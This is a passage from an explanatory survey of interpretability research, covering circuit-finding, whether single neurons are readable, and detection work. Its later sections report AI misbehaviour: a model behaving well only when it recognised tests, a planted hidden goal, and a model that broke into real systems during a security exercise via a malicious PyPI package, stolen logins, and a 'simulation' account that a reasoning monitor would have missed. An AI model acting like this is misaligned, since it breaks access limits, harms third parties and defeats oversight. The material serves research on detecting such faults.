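Researchers can also test a method on a mechanism they already know. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, tested attribution graphs this way, using the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Michael Hanna and colleagues had partly worked out how GPT-2 small completes such prompts in a 2023 study. Several neurons in the model's MLP layers jointly raise the scores of years after the starting year and lower those of earlier ones.

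The graph led to features that do something similar, without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the match was imperfect. The most influential feature for one of the predicted years promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another worked only for starting years from 06 to 14, and a third promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of five.

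Goodfire selected all of these features using a single prompt and measured each one's direct effect on the scores, which leaves out how features work together. Either limitation could explain the differences. The transcoder may also have divided the mechanism into pieces that the model doesn't use separately. Since the original account was only partial, the comparison can't show which explanation is right.

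Planted circuits avoid this uncertainty because their designers know every step. But a model written by a program may be much tidier than a trained one, so a method that succeeds on planted circuits may fail on ordinary ones. MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, instead gives higher scores to circuits that preserve a model's performance with few components. A version of EAP-IG has the best average score on its circuit tests. Li and Subramani found that EAP-IG's circuits were almost interchangeable between tasks, so a high score on MIB does not guarantee that a circuit is specific to its task. Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of benchmark rely on the assumption that there is one correct or smallest circuit.

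### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Checking every possible circuit is feasible only in tiny networks. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, which can be combined in roughly 10^9,600 ways. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2024), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the problem of finding circuits are intractable, including finding a smallest circuit that preserves a network's behaviour. This means that, under standard assumptions, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with network size. Finding several kinds of approximate solution is also intractable.

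These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every possible network, but trained networks may have regularities that make the search easier. Towell and Shavlik's MofN avoided an exponential search by treating similar weights as interchangeable. Researchers can also narrow the search first, as Yavuz did by choosing 12 neurons before testing all their combinations, although this may exclude a better circuit. It is also much easier to find a circuit from which no single connection can be removed than to prove that no smaller circuit exists anywhere in the network.

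A trace also does not have to be the smallest possible. For the sentences about John and Mary, the three-connection circuit is far smaller than the name circuit, but the smaller circuit depends on a head that normally lowers the score of the correct name.

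## From 2025: whether single neurons can be read after all

Researchers stopped reading single neurons because some of them, like the InceptionV1 neuron for cats and cars, seemed to have unrelated meanings. The superposition hypothesis explained this as several features sharing one neuron. Researchers then turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which replace the neurons with learned features but reproduce the original network only approximately. Since November 2025, several groups have argued that the neurons in MLP layers may be readable without being replaced.

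### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers at Transluce, an organisation that builds tools for overseeing AI, presented the first evidence in November 2025 and followed with a full paper in January 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits made of neurons with circuits made of sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with 8 billion weights.

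The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "does" rather than "do" after "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers estimated how much each neuron affected the difference between the two verbs' scores, kept the neurons with the largest effects as the circuit, and set all the others to their average activations. They chose the neurons using 300 sentence pairs for each kind of sentence and tested the circuit on 40 other pairs.

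If m is the average score difference, they measured:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(everything else) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here "nothing" means every neuron is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it performs the whole task, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model can't perform any of it.

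In the cat-and-dog network, "cat" is ahead by 5 for the input (3, 1). If every hidden neuron is set to its average over the inputs (3, 1) and (3, 4), "cat" is behind by 4.5.

| Circuit | Lead of "cat" in the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| h1 and h3 | 6 | 1.11 | −0.11 |

Earlier comparisons had found that circuits of neurons had to be much larger than circuits of learned features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the earlier studies' use of MLP layer outputs, which are weighted mixtures of the neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages training to align the network's computations with single neurons rather than with the mixtures.

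The other choice was how to estimate a neuron's effect. Integrated gradients took ten backward runs and can be inaccurate in deep models. The team replaced it with RelP, a method based on relevance propagation:

effect = (activation for this sentence − activation for the paired sentence) × gradient

The researchers computed the gradient in a version of the model that keeps the attention, the rescaling factors and the curved part of each neuron's function fixed at their values from the real run. Where the model multiplies two signals, each receives half the credit. The method then needs only one backward run. The researchers tested the resulting circuits in the original model, with nothing frozen.

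With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, though the model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token. Neurons did as well as sparse autoencoder features. The team also repeated the Dallas example from Anthropic's attribution graphs. They found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer. Because they used the model's own neurons, they didn't have to train a transcoder or add error nodes.

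These tasks are simple, and Transluce researchers have remarked that neuron circuits were not enough for complex behaviour. Even a small circuit may still be hard to read, because following 200 neurons requires knowing what each of them does.

### A new reading of the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who helped discover the InceptionV1 circuits and now works at Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that most neurons have a readable meaning. He no longer accepts the best-known evidence against this view, including some that he helped publish. He presents his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, as an informal working hypothesis.

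According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report on the essay by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Foxes' pointed faces, flames, the fronts of cars and the jets of a fireboat raise its activation, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that the procedure for generating the older pictures tended to add whiskers and fur.

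Cammarata's team changed feature visualisation in two ways. They restricted the generated images to ones that excite the neuron in the same way real photographs do. They also generated images that suppress the neuron as much as possible, because a correct label should explain both what most excites the neuron and what most suppresses it.

The new reading is plausible, and Geirhos and colleagues had already shown that generated images can mislead. But the new images also depend on settings researchers choose, and in 2020 the team had considered and rejected a shared shape. Drawings of plain V shapes would be a more direct test, as drawn curves were for the curve detectors.

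The other retraction concerns the original example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Leiphone reports that these neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and looks symmetrical, which is true of many pictures of dogs and also of cars seen from the front. The signal then continues to the circuits for both classes. Cammarata adds that superposition would require a later neuron to read the combination and recover a hidden car, and that no neuron does this. Cammarata also knows of no other published circuit with this shape.

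If this is right, the original circuit is no longer evidence of superposition. The hypothesis could still be true, because *Toy Models of Superposition* showed that ordinary training can produce superposition when features are rare. It is still uncertain how often this happens in networks trained on photographs or text.

### Retraining InceptionV1

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are now easy to interpret. On this account, the original design made neurons in the deep layers hard to interpret, and weak tools made them seem even harder.

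Cammarata also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, which separated into particular kinds of car in the larger ones. Under the superposition hypothesis, one might instead expect neurons in the smaller versions to combine unrelated concepts.

Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. All ten neurons were readable. One detected curves and rings, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others detected round shapes.

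This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons always leads to arbitrary mixtures. However, it isn't a strong test of the toy-model account, in which superposition helps only when features rarely occur together. Curves occur in nearly every photograph, so under that account a network short of neurons should merge or drop them. Narrowing a later layer, whose features are rarer, would be more informative.

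*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 study by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel, had found no such improvement in newer networks. The researchers tested how well people could predict what activates a neuron by showing them images that activated it strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asking which of two new images would activate it more. They collected more than 130,000 responses covering 767 units in nine image networks. Larger networks and larger training sets made no difference, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1.

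Cammarata found readable neurons at every size, which fits the finding that scale brings no benefit. The finding about newer architectures is harder to reconcile with his results. The two studies used different networks and pictures, and better tools may explain part of the difference. But participants in the 2023 study had to make predictions that could be wrong, which is a stricter test than a researcher's judgement that a neuron makes sense. Running the same experiment on the retrained InceptionV1 would allow a direct comparison.

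### Neurons that branch out

Some neurons still respond to things that look unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of these cases to "recursive generalization", meaning that a neuron first responds to one thing during training and then adds related things step by step. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Leiphone described an image neuron that first responded to rapeseed flowers. Its responses spread to other yellow things, round things and things found in flower fields, including dogs, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

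Researchers can test recursive generalization against superposition because it implies that each new response should grow out of an existing one, whereas features that share a neuron under superposition need not have anything in common. Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least readable neurons he could find and saw them expand into neighbouring concepts.

However, people can connect almost any two things given enough steps. Rapeseed to flower field to dog is a reasonable chain, but someone could probably invent one just as reasonable for a random pair. Researchers could check for this by asking raters to tell actual neurons' responses from shuffled ones, without telling them which groups are real.

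Such a neuron's weights are also just as ambiguous when its history makes sense. To find out whether dogs or broccoli matter for a given photograph, researchers still have to check which earlier neurons activated the neuron.

### What the 90% estimate counts

For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a neuron in this kind of model can have a strongly negative activation, because it multiplies two sums:

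activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the list of numbers entering the layer, and g and u are the neuron's two sets of incoming weights. The SiLU function, z / (1 + e^−z), works as a gate that is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. If the first sum is 3, the activation is about 2.86 × (−2) = −5.7 when the second sum is −2, and +5.7 when the second sum is 2. Positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the rest of the model, so they may need separate labels.

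The 90% figure depends on two judgments by the researcher. The first is how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines. The second is what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages belong together. In smaller samples limited to strong activations, Cammarata found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He considers a single score unimportant and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

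In 2023, a project at OpenAI that Cammarata had started used one language model to describe neurons and then tested whether the descriptions were good enough to simulate the neurons' activations. It found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In an Anthropic study of a small model that same year, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The 2023 figure of 1.7% was for an older model and required descriptions that could reproduce activations, while the 2026 estimate of 90% is based on how many jobs a pole has. Better tools account for some of the change. For example, one job of the *Titanic* neuron seemed unrelated but turned out to be predicting the word "boat". The earlier tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

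### Keeping 320 neurons out of 4,096

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), replaced some of the essay's informal judgements with measurements. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer divides its neurons into groups called experts and a component called the router picks a few experts for each token. The paper's five authors, including Cammarata, are all at Goodfire.

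The first experiment tested how many neurons the model needs at once. In every layer, the experts chosen for each token have 4,096 neurons. Keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss started at 2.0 (an invented figure), it would rise to 2.058, and the typical probability of the right token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. The weak activations therefore have a small effect on average, but they could have larger effects on unusual text, which ordinary text samples may hardly contain.

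To find out what each neuron does, the team next traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron responded mainly to Colorado but had a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes address the problem of ambiguous weights more directly than labels do, because they identify a neuron's role in a given context. The researchers say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

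### Testing the descriptions

Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron, and tested the descriptions in three ways.

| Test | What a description has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Let another model predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Let a model estimate the activation at each token | 73% of the restorable damage recovered |
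| Writing text | Let an agent write a passage that excites the neuron | Stronger activations than any in 10 billion tokens of text |

The detection test is the easiest. A model told that a neuron responds to Colorado can separate a passage about Denver from a random one about cooking. It would need much more information to separate a passage about Denver from one about Salt Lake City, so the 95% result doesn't show how precise the descriptions are.

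The simulation test is more demanding because it checks whether a description can do the neuron's job. The researchers switch a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions. They then put back activations estimated from the description alone and measure how much of the damage disappears:

recovery = (loss without the neuron − loss with simulated activations) / (loss without the neuron − best achievable loss)

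Suppose that switching off a neuron raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and that the best achievable repair lowers it to 2.002. If the simulated activations lower it to 2.004, they recover 0.006 of a possible 0.008, or 75%.

The 73% covers only the range where the neuron is strongly active, and it applies to single neurons in an otherwise intact model. If researchers replaced many neurons with their descriptions at once, the errors might cancel out or build up from layer to layer. If the model still worked, that would be much stronger evidence, comparable to the evidence from the hand-set curve detectors.

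Labels based on existing text may describe only what the neuron's top examples happen to share. The writing test addresses this problem, because an agent that can use the label to write a passage that activates the neuron more strongly has found at least part of the cause. But as with feature visualisation, an extreme example may not show how the neuron typically behaves.

### Reading what a neuron adds

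Descriptions like these are mostly about what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project of the Anthropic Fellows Program, looks at what the neuron does next. An MLP neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, w, by its activation and adds the result to the running sum that passes through the model. Only the activation changes with the text, so *Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on.

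In the cat-and-dog network, a neuron's effect on the scores is easy to read. Each unit of activation in h1 adds 2 to the cat score and subtracts 1 from the dog score. In a language model, later layers process what a neuron adds before it reaches the scores, so Shone and Dunlap needed a way to account for those layers.

They used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words. It works as follows:

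1. At one layer, calculate how a small change to each number in the running sum would change each number in the final layer. The table of these effects is the Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in many texts, which gives a single table, J.
3. Multiply w by J, apply the final rescaling and then apply the weights that turn the final list into token scores.

Suppose a neuron adds 1 unit to the first number in the running sum for each unit of activation. On average, later layers turn each unit of that number into 3 units of the second number in the final list, and each of those 3 units adds 0.5 to the score for "John". Ignoring the rescaling, an activation of 4 then adds about 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 6 to that score. The older logit lens skips the Jacobian and applies the final weights directly, so it would give the wrong result for the first number in this example.

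The same method assigns every token a direction in each layer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, defines J-space as everything that can be built by combining a few of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues argue that this is roughly where a model keeps the concepts it can report and use in reasoning, while much of its other processing happens automatically. The review notes that J-space is meant only as an approximation of such a workspace.

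### Two kinds of John

Shone and Dunlap's best example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" for two unrelated prompts. One is about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who looked only at these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic. An automated description of when it fires didn't mention the name.

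Shone and Dunlap tested three common reasons for abandoning neurons, and switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers to check the results:

- Neurons respond to unrelated inputs. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- The way a model represents a concept changes between layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
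- Facts are spread over many neurons. It usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The last result fits the difficulty researchers had in finding a single layer that holds a fact. If several neurons contribute related pieces, editing any of several places may change the answer, yet a person can still read the pieces. The first result counts only the concepts that a neuron contributes at the same moment, so a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and a different one when it is negative would still count as contributing a single concept.

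All these readings depend on how well the J-lens works. Because it uses an average, it can be wrong about a particular prompt, much as Olden's totals can be wrong about a single decision. It also describes contributions in terms of tokens, so a neuron that tracks something without a name, such as how deeply brackets are nested, may be hard to read this way.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some text positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, calculates a Jacobian for each group and learns a weight for each. In practice, the weighting mostly discards the bad ones. The lens more reliably revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

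*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. More data and four other checks didn't change the result. These are small models from 2019, so the J-lens may still work on Llama, but its accuracy has to be checked for each model.

### More neurons in larger models

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model needed per token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

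The share of neurons fell as models grew, but the number rose in all four families of dense models, which use all their neurons for every token.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
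| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons active at any moment fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Whether such a model becomes cleaner with size therefore depends on whether the reader cares about the share of active neurons or their number, since explaining one token would mean reading 20 times as many.

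The study also casts doubt on the result for Goodfire's own model. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai counted that expert too, Tigges and colleagues' rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12% for the same loss.

Expert neurons may also look more selective than they are, because the router sends each expert only certain tokens. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program made neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. The study doesn't include this check for Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

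These numbers are consistent with the circuits of about 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found. Those circuits explain why the model prefers one verb to another, with averages used for everything else. The larger numbers are what it takes to keep all of the model's predictions nearly intact, including its grammar, facts and style. A trace of one choice can therefore be short even when a full account of the same token is long. The study doesn't cover labels yet, but inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% estimate next.

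### What might remain tangled

Even if single neurons are readable, the signals between them may not be. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the running sum but not in the neurons. One reason is that if features interfered everywhere, the noise would disrupt the calculation, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saves. The other is that the running sum needs compression much more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, the running sum has 4,096 numbers at each position, but every layer has 14,336 neurons that write to it, so their outputs can't all be at right angles to one another.

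In that case, Cammarata could be right about neurons and learned features could still be useful. Researchers might read the MLP layers neuron by neuron but still need other methods for the running sum and the attention heads.

An older network, AlexNet, also provides evidence against relying on single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. Explanations based on the components were both more complete and easier to interpret. Bau and colleagues had found AlexNet's neurons more meaningful than random mixtures of them. Both results can be right, because neurons can be better than most directions without being the best. The advantage of principal components may not carry over to newer designs, which Cammarata says are cleaner.

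testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. It is also uncertain whether the methods would work on companies' own models, whose architectures are not public.

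### How 90% and 0.01% can both be right

Other researchers criticised the essay more broadly. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it doesn't significantly change the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the most advanced models, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

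Potts's criticism was fairer in October than it is now, because measurements published in November by Tigges and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap support the claim that many neurons have a short and useful description. The measurements don't yet show that researchers can use such descriptions to explain complicated behaviour, which is closer to what Nanda and Hilton seem to doubt. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

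Hilton's figure and the 90% estimate measure different things, so they don't conflict. The 90% estimate is the share of neuron poles with one main job, while Hilton's figure is the share of a model's inner workings that anyone understands, including how neurons influence one another. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron can affect every neuron in later layers, which makes about 100 billion pairs. Someone who had labelled every neuron and explained a million of these connections would have explained 0.001% of them, not counting the attention heads. This is only one way to count, and most of the connections probably matter little, but it shows that labelling neurons falls far short of a full account.

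The cat-and-dog network has the same gap on a small scale. For positive inputs, h1 is active when x2 is less than twice x1, h2 is active when x2 is greater than x1, and h3 is always active. These labels for the hidden neurons are simple and correct, but like an on/off rule, they don't record how strongly each neuron fires. They can't explain why the network classifies (3, 1) as cat and (3, 2) as dog, because both inputs activate h1 and h3 but not h2.

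## From 2025: what tracing has been used for, and why laboratories changed their aims

One reason to look inside a model is to catch faults that testing from outside would miss. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) compares testing a model's behaviour for deceit to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answer may be informative, but you can't rely on it. Amodei wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for models, and strongly expected researchers to have one within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

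Researchers have since inspected models with various faults, some planted and some real. In the cases below, they mostly read a single internal signal instead of tracing a path. By December 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both moved away from fully understanding a model as their main aim.

### A fault planted on purpose

Amodei describes an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault and several "blue teams" had to identify it. More than one blue team succeeded, but Amodei credits interpretability tools in only some of the successful investigations. The exercise is therefore evidence that these tools can help, but not that they were necessary.

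The fault was a hidden goal that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained into the model. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. Since an autoencoder describes the activations in one layer, it can show that a model represents a goal without showing how the goal leads to an answer.

Google DeepMind praises the exercise but notes that the blue teams received a collection of documents that included the suspicious ones used to plant the goal. As a result, some solutions amounted to an elaborate search of the training data, and it is unclear whether they would work on a goal that nobody had planted.

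### A model that recognised its tests

In Anthropic's usual tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a 0% rate of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers intend). But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. When a team led by Jack Lindsey weakened the model's internal signal that it was being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

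The team used a steering vector, which is a direction in a layer's activations that researchers add or subtract while the model runs:

1. Record the activations for a prompt that suggests a test, x(test), and for a similar prompt that doesn't, x(other).
2. Subtract one from the other to get the vector, v = x(test) − x(other).
3. While the model works on new prompts, replace its activations x with x − αv, where α sets the strength.

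The cat-and-dog network can be steered in the same way. Its hidden activations are (5, 0, 5) for the input (3, 1), a cat, and (2, 1, 11) for the input (3, 4), a dog. Subtracting the cat's activations from the dog's gives (−3, 1, 6). Adding this difference to the activations for another cat, with input (6, 2), changes them from (10, 0, 10) to (7, 1, 16). The cat score falls from 10 to 1 and the dog score rises from 0 to 10. Someone could do this without knowing what any of the three neurons computes.

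This is the clearest case here in which inspecting a model's internals revealed something that outside tests had missed, but the team did not trace a path. They changed one signal and did not explain how the model recognised a test or how recognising it affected the model's choices. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, emphasises that simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not improve on it.

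The 8% figure relies on the vector representing only awareness of being tested. If it also represents something related to misbehaviour, subtracting the vector could cause misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Google DeepMind raises this possibility but doubts that it happened here. Steering can also create activations that no input would produce, as it did with (7, 1, 16) in the small network.

### Turning activations into sentences

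To build a steering vector, researchers have to know which concept they are looking for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not require this, because it translates activations into ordinary text. One copy of the model under study learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, so a description has to preserve information about the activation.

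Anthropic researchers used the method in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its output.

Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, even if they are false. A description could include a plausible but false detail, or the two copies could develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their examples with other methods, such as changing the prompt. Even a correct description covers only one moment in the calculation, and doesn't show what produced the activation or whether the answer depended on it.

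The method also partly addresses Google DeepMind's objection to the hidden-goal exercise. In an automated version of such an audit, AI agents that could read these descriptions did better than agents with other tools. They could succeed even without the faulty model's training data, although researchers had again planted the fault.

### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking part in security exercises and had to find a secret piece of information on a fictional company's system. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

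In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to operational failures. In a later assessment, it withdrew that judgement because it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

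The investigators compared several kinds of evidence about Mythos 5. One kind came from resampling, in which they edited the evidence shown to the model and then restarted it from chosen points in the record.

| Method | Finding | Looks inside the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Read its written reasoning | It called the environment a simulation, but sometimes noted that its next step would work either way | No |
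| Resample with edited evidence | Clearer signs of a real system hardly changed its actions; it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous | No |
| Show single results to fresh copies of the model | The copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system | No |
| Ask follow-up questions | It admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer | No |
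| Analyse its activations | They weakly suggested that some statements did not match its internal state | Yes |

The strongest evidence came from methods that only changed or read text. Resampling works like patching, but the researcher replaces part of the prompt instead of an activation. It can show that a piece of evidence affects the model's actions, but not which internal steps produce the effect. The analysis of activations added a reason to doubt the model's own account, but the assessment's summary calls that evidence weak. It reports no path from the signs of a real system to the decision to attack.

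In another incident, activations from an unreleased research model again weakly suggested that it had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue its task. Anthropic also searched its training data and earlier models, but found no single root cause for this kind of biased reasoning.

Still, the Mythos 5 incident is a strong argument for better inspection. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and found it would have missed this incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Nor had Anthropic foreseen misbehaviour this severe from its audit before release. In late 2026, the company was therefore still far from reliably detecting most problems.

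Current tracing methods are also poorly suited to such cases. An attribution graph explains the choice of one token, but each run in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours and involved a very large number of tokens. An investigator would have to find the few choices that mattered before tracing anything.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Google DeepMind began to change course after testing whether features from sparse autoencoders were useful for a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported how well the features detected harmful intent in users' messages. They compared them with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations x:

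harmful if w · x + b > 0

A probe based on an autoencoder applies the same kind of rule to the strengths of the autoencoder's features. The researchers had expected it to do better on messages unlike those in its training data, because a rule built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on chance patterns in that data. It did worse than the ordinary probe, which also required less computation.

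The likely reason is that an autoencoder reproduces only part of each activation. If some evidence of harmful intent is in the part left out, an ordinary probe can use it but a probe on the autoencoder's features can't. Google DeepMind notes that larger autoencoders find concepts in what smaller ones leave out, so the missing part isn't just noise.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also found that probes on autoencoder features did not consistently beat simple alternatives. The features had looked promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simpler methods achieved similar results. The blog post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that the usual measure of progress, how accurately an autoencoder reconstructs activations, may be a poor guide to its usefulness. Google DeepMind cites a partial exception,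 a study in which autoencoder features seemed better for detecting personal information, though not on English-only data.

These results weaken the case for using features as detectors more than the case for using them in a trace. A probe can detect harmful intent without showing how the model uses that information, so it can't replace an attribution graph. However, Google DeepMind expects transcoders, which attribution graphs rely on, to have similar strengths and weaknesses to autoencoders. It still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but recommends that researchers who already know what they want to study collect examples of it instead.

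### Google DeepMind's move to practical tasks

In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of "pragmatic interpretability". Part of its argument is that a full account may be out of reach:

- Networks compensate for damage, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, which makes ablation misleading.
- Autoencoders leave a substantial error, and the team sees no sign that it will go away.
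- Models increasingly work as agents. They choose many tokens partly at random, use tools and react to the results, so the process to be explained is much longer than a single run through the network.
- Models designed to be readable, such as the weight-sparse transformers from OpenAI, show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace leading models.

These obstacles don't prove that full tracing is impossible, and the team says it can't rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda, who leads the team, had been more pessimistic three months earlier, in an interview for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The interviewer, Wiblin, summarised Nanda's view as that the most ambitious version of the project is "probably dead". Nanda recommended a portfolio of partial methods, including simple probes.

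The team explains the results so far by suggesting that models contain some prominent, readable structure and many less prominent, messy rules of thumb, and that research has succeeded on the readable structure but made little progress on the rest. If this is right, a short trace can identify the main reasons for an answer but will miss some of the small influences. This is close to Lillicrap and Kording's view that much of what a network stores follows no compact rule.

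The team also argues that other work will produce useful results sooner, which could be true even if full tracing is possible. It wants results within about ten years, and gives particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) arrives within two to five. It thinks it learned little from lowering reconstruction error, its main measure in 2024, because nobody knew how low the error had to be. It now tests its work on "proxy tasks", which have a clear result and stand in for a larger goal, such as extracting a planted goal or predicting how a small change to a prompt will change a model's behaviour.

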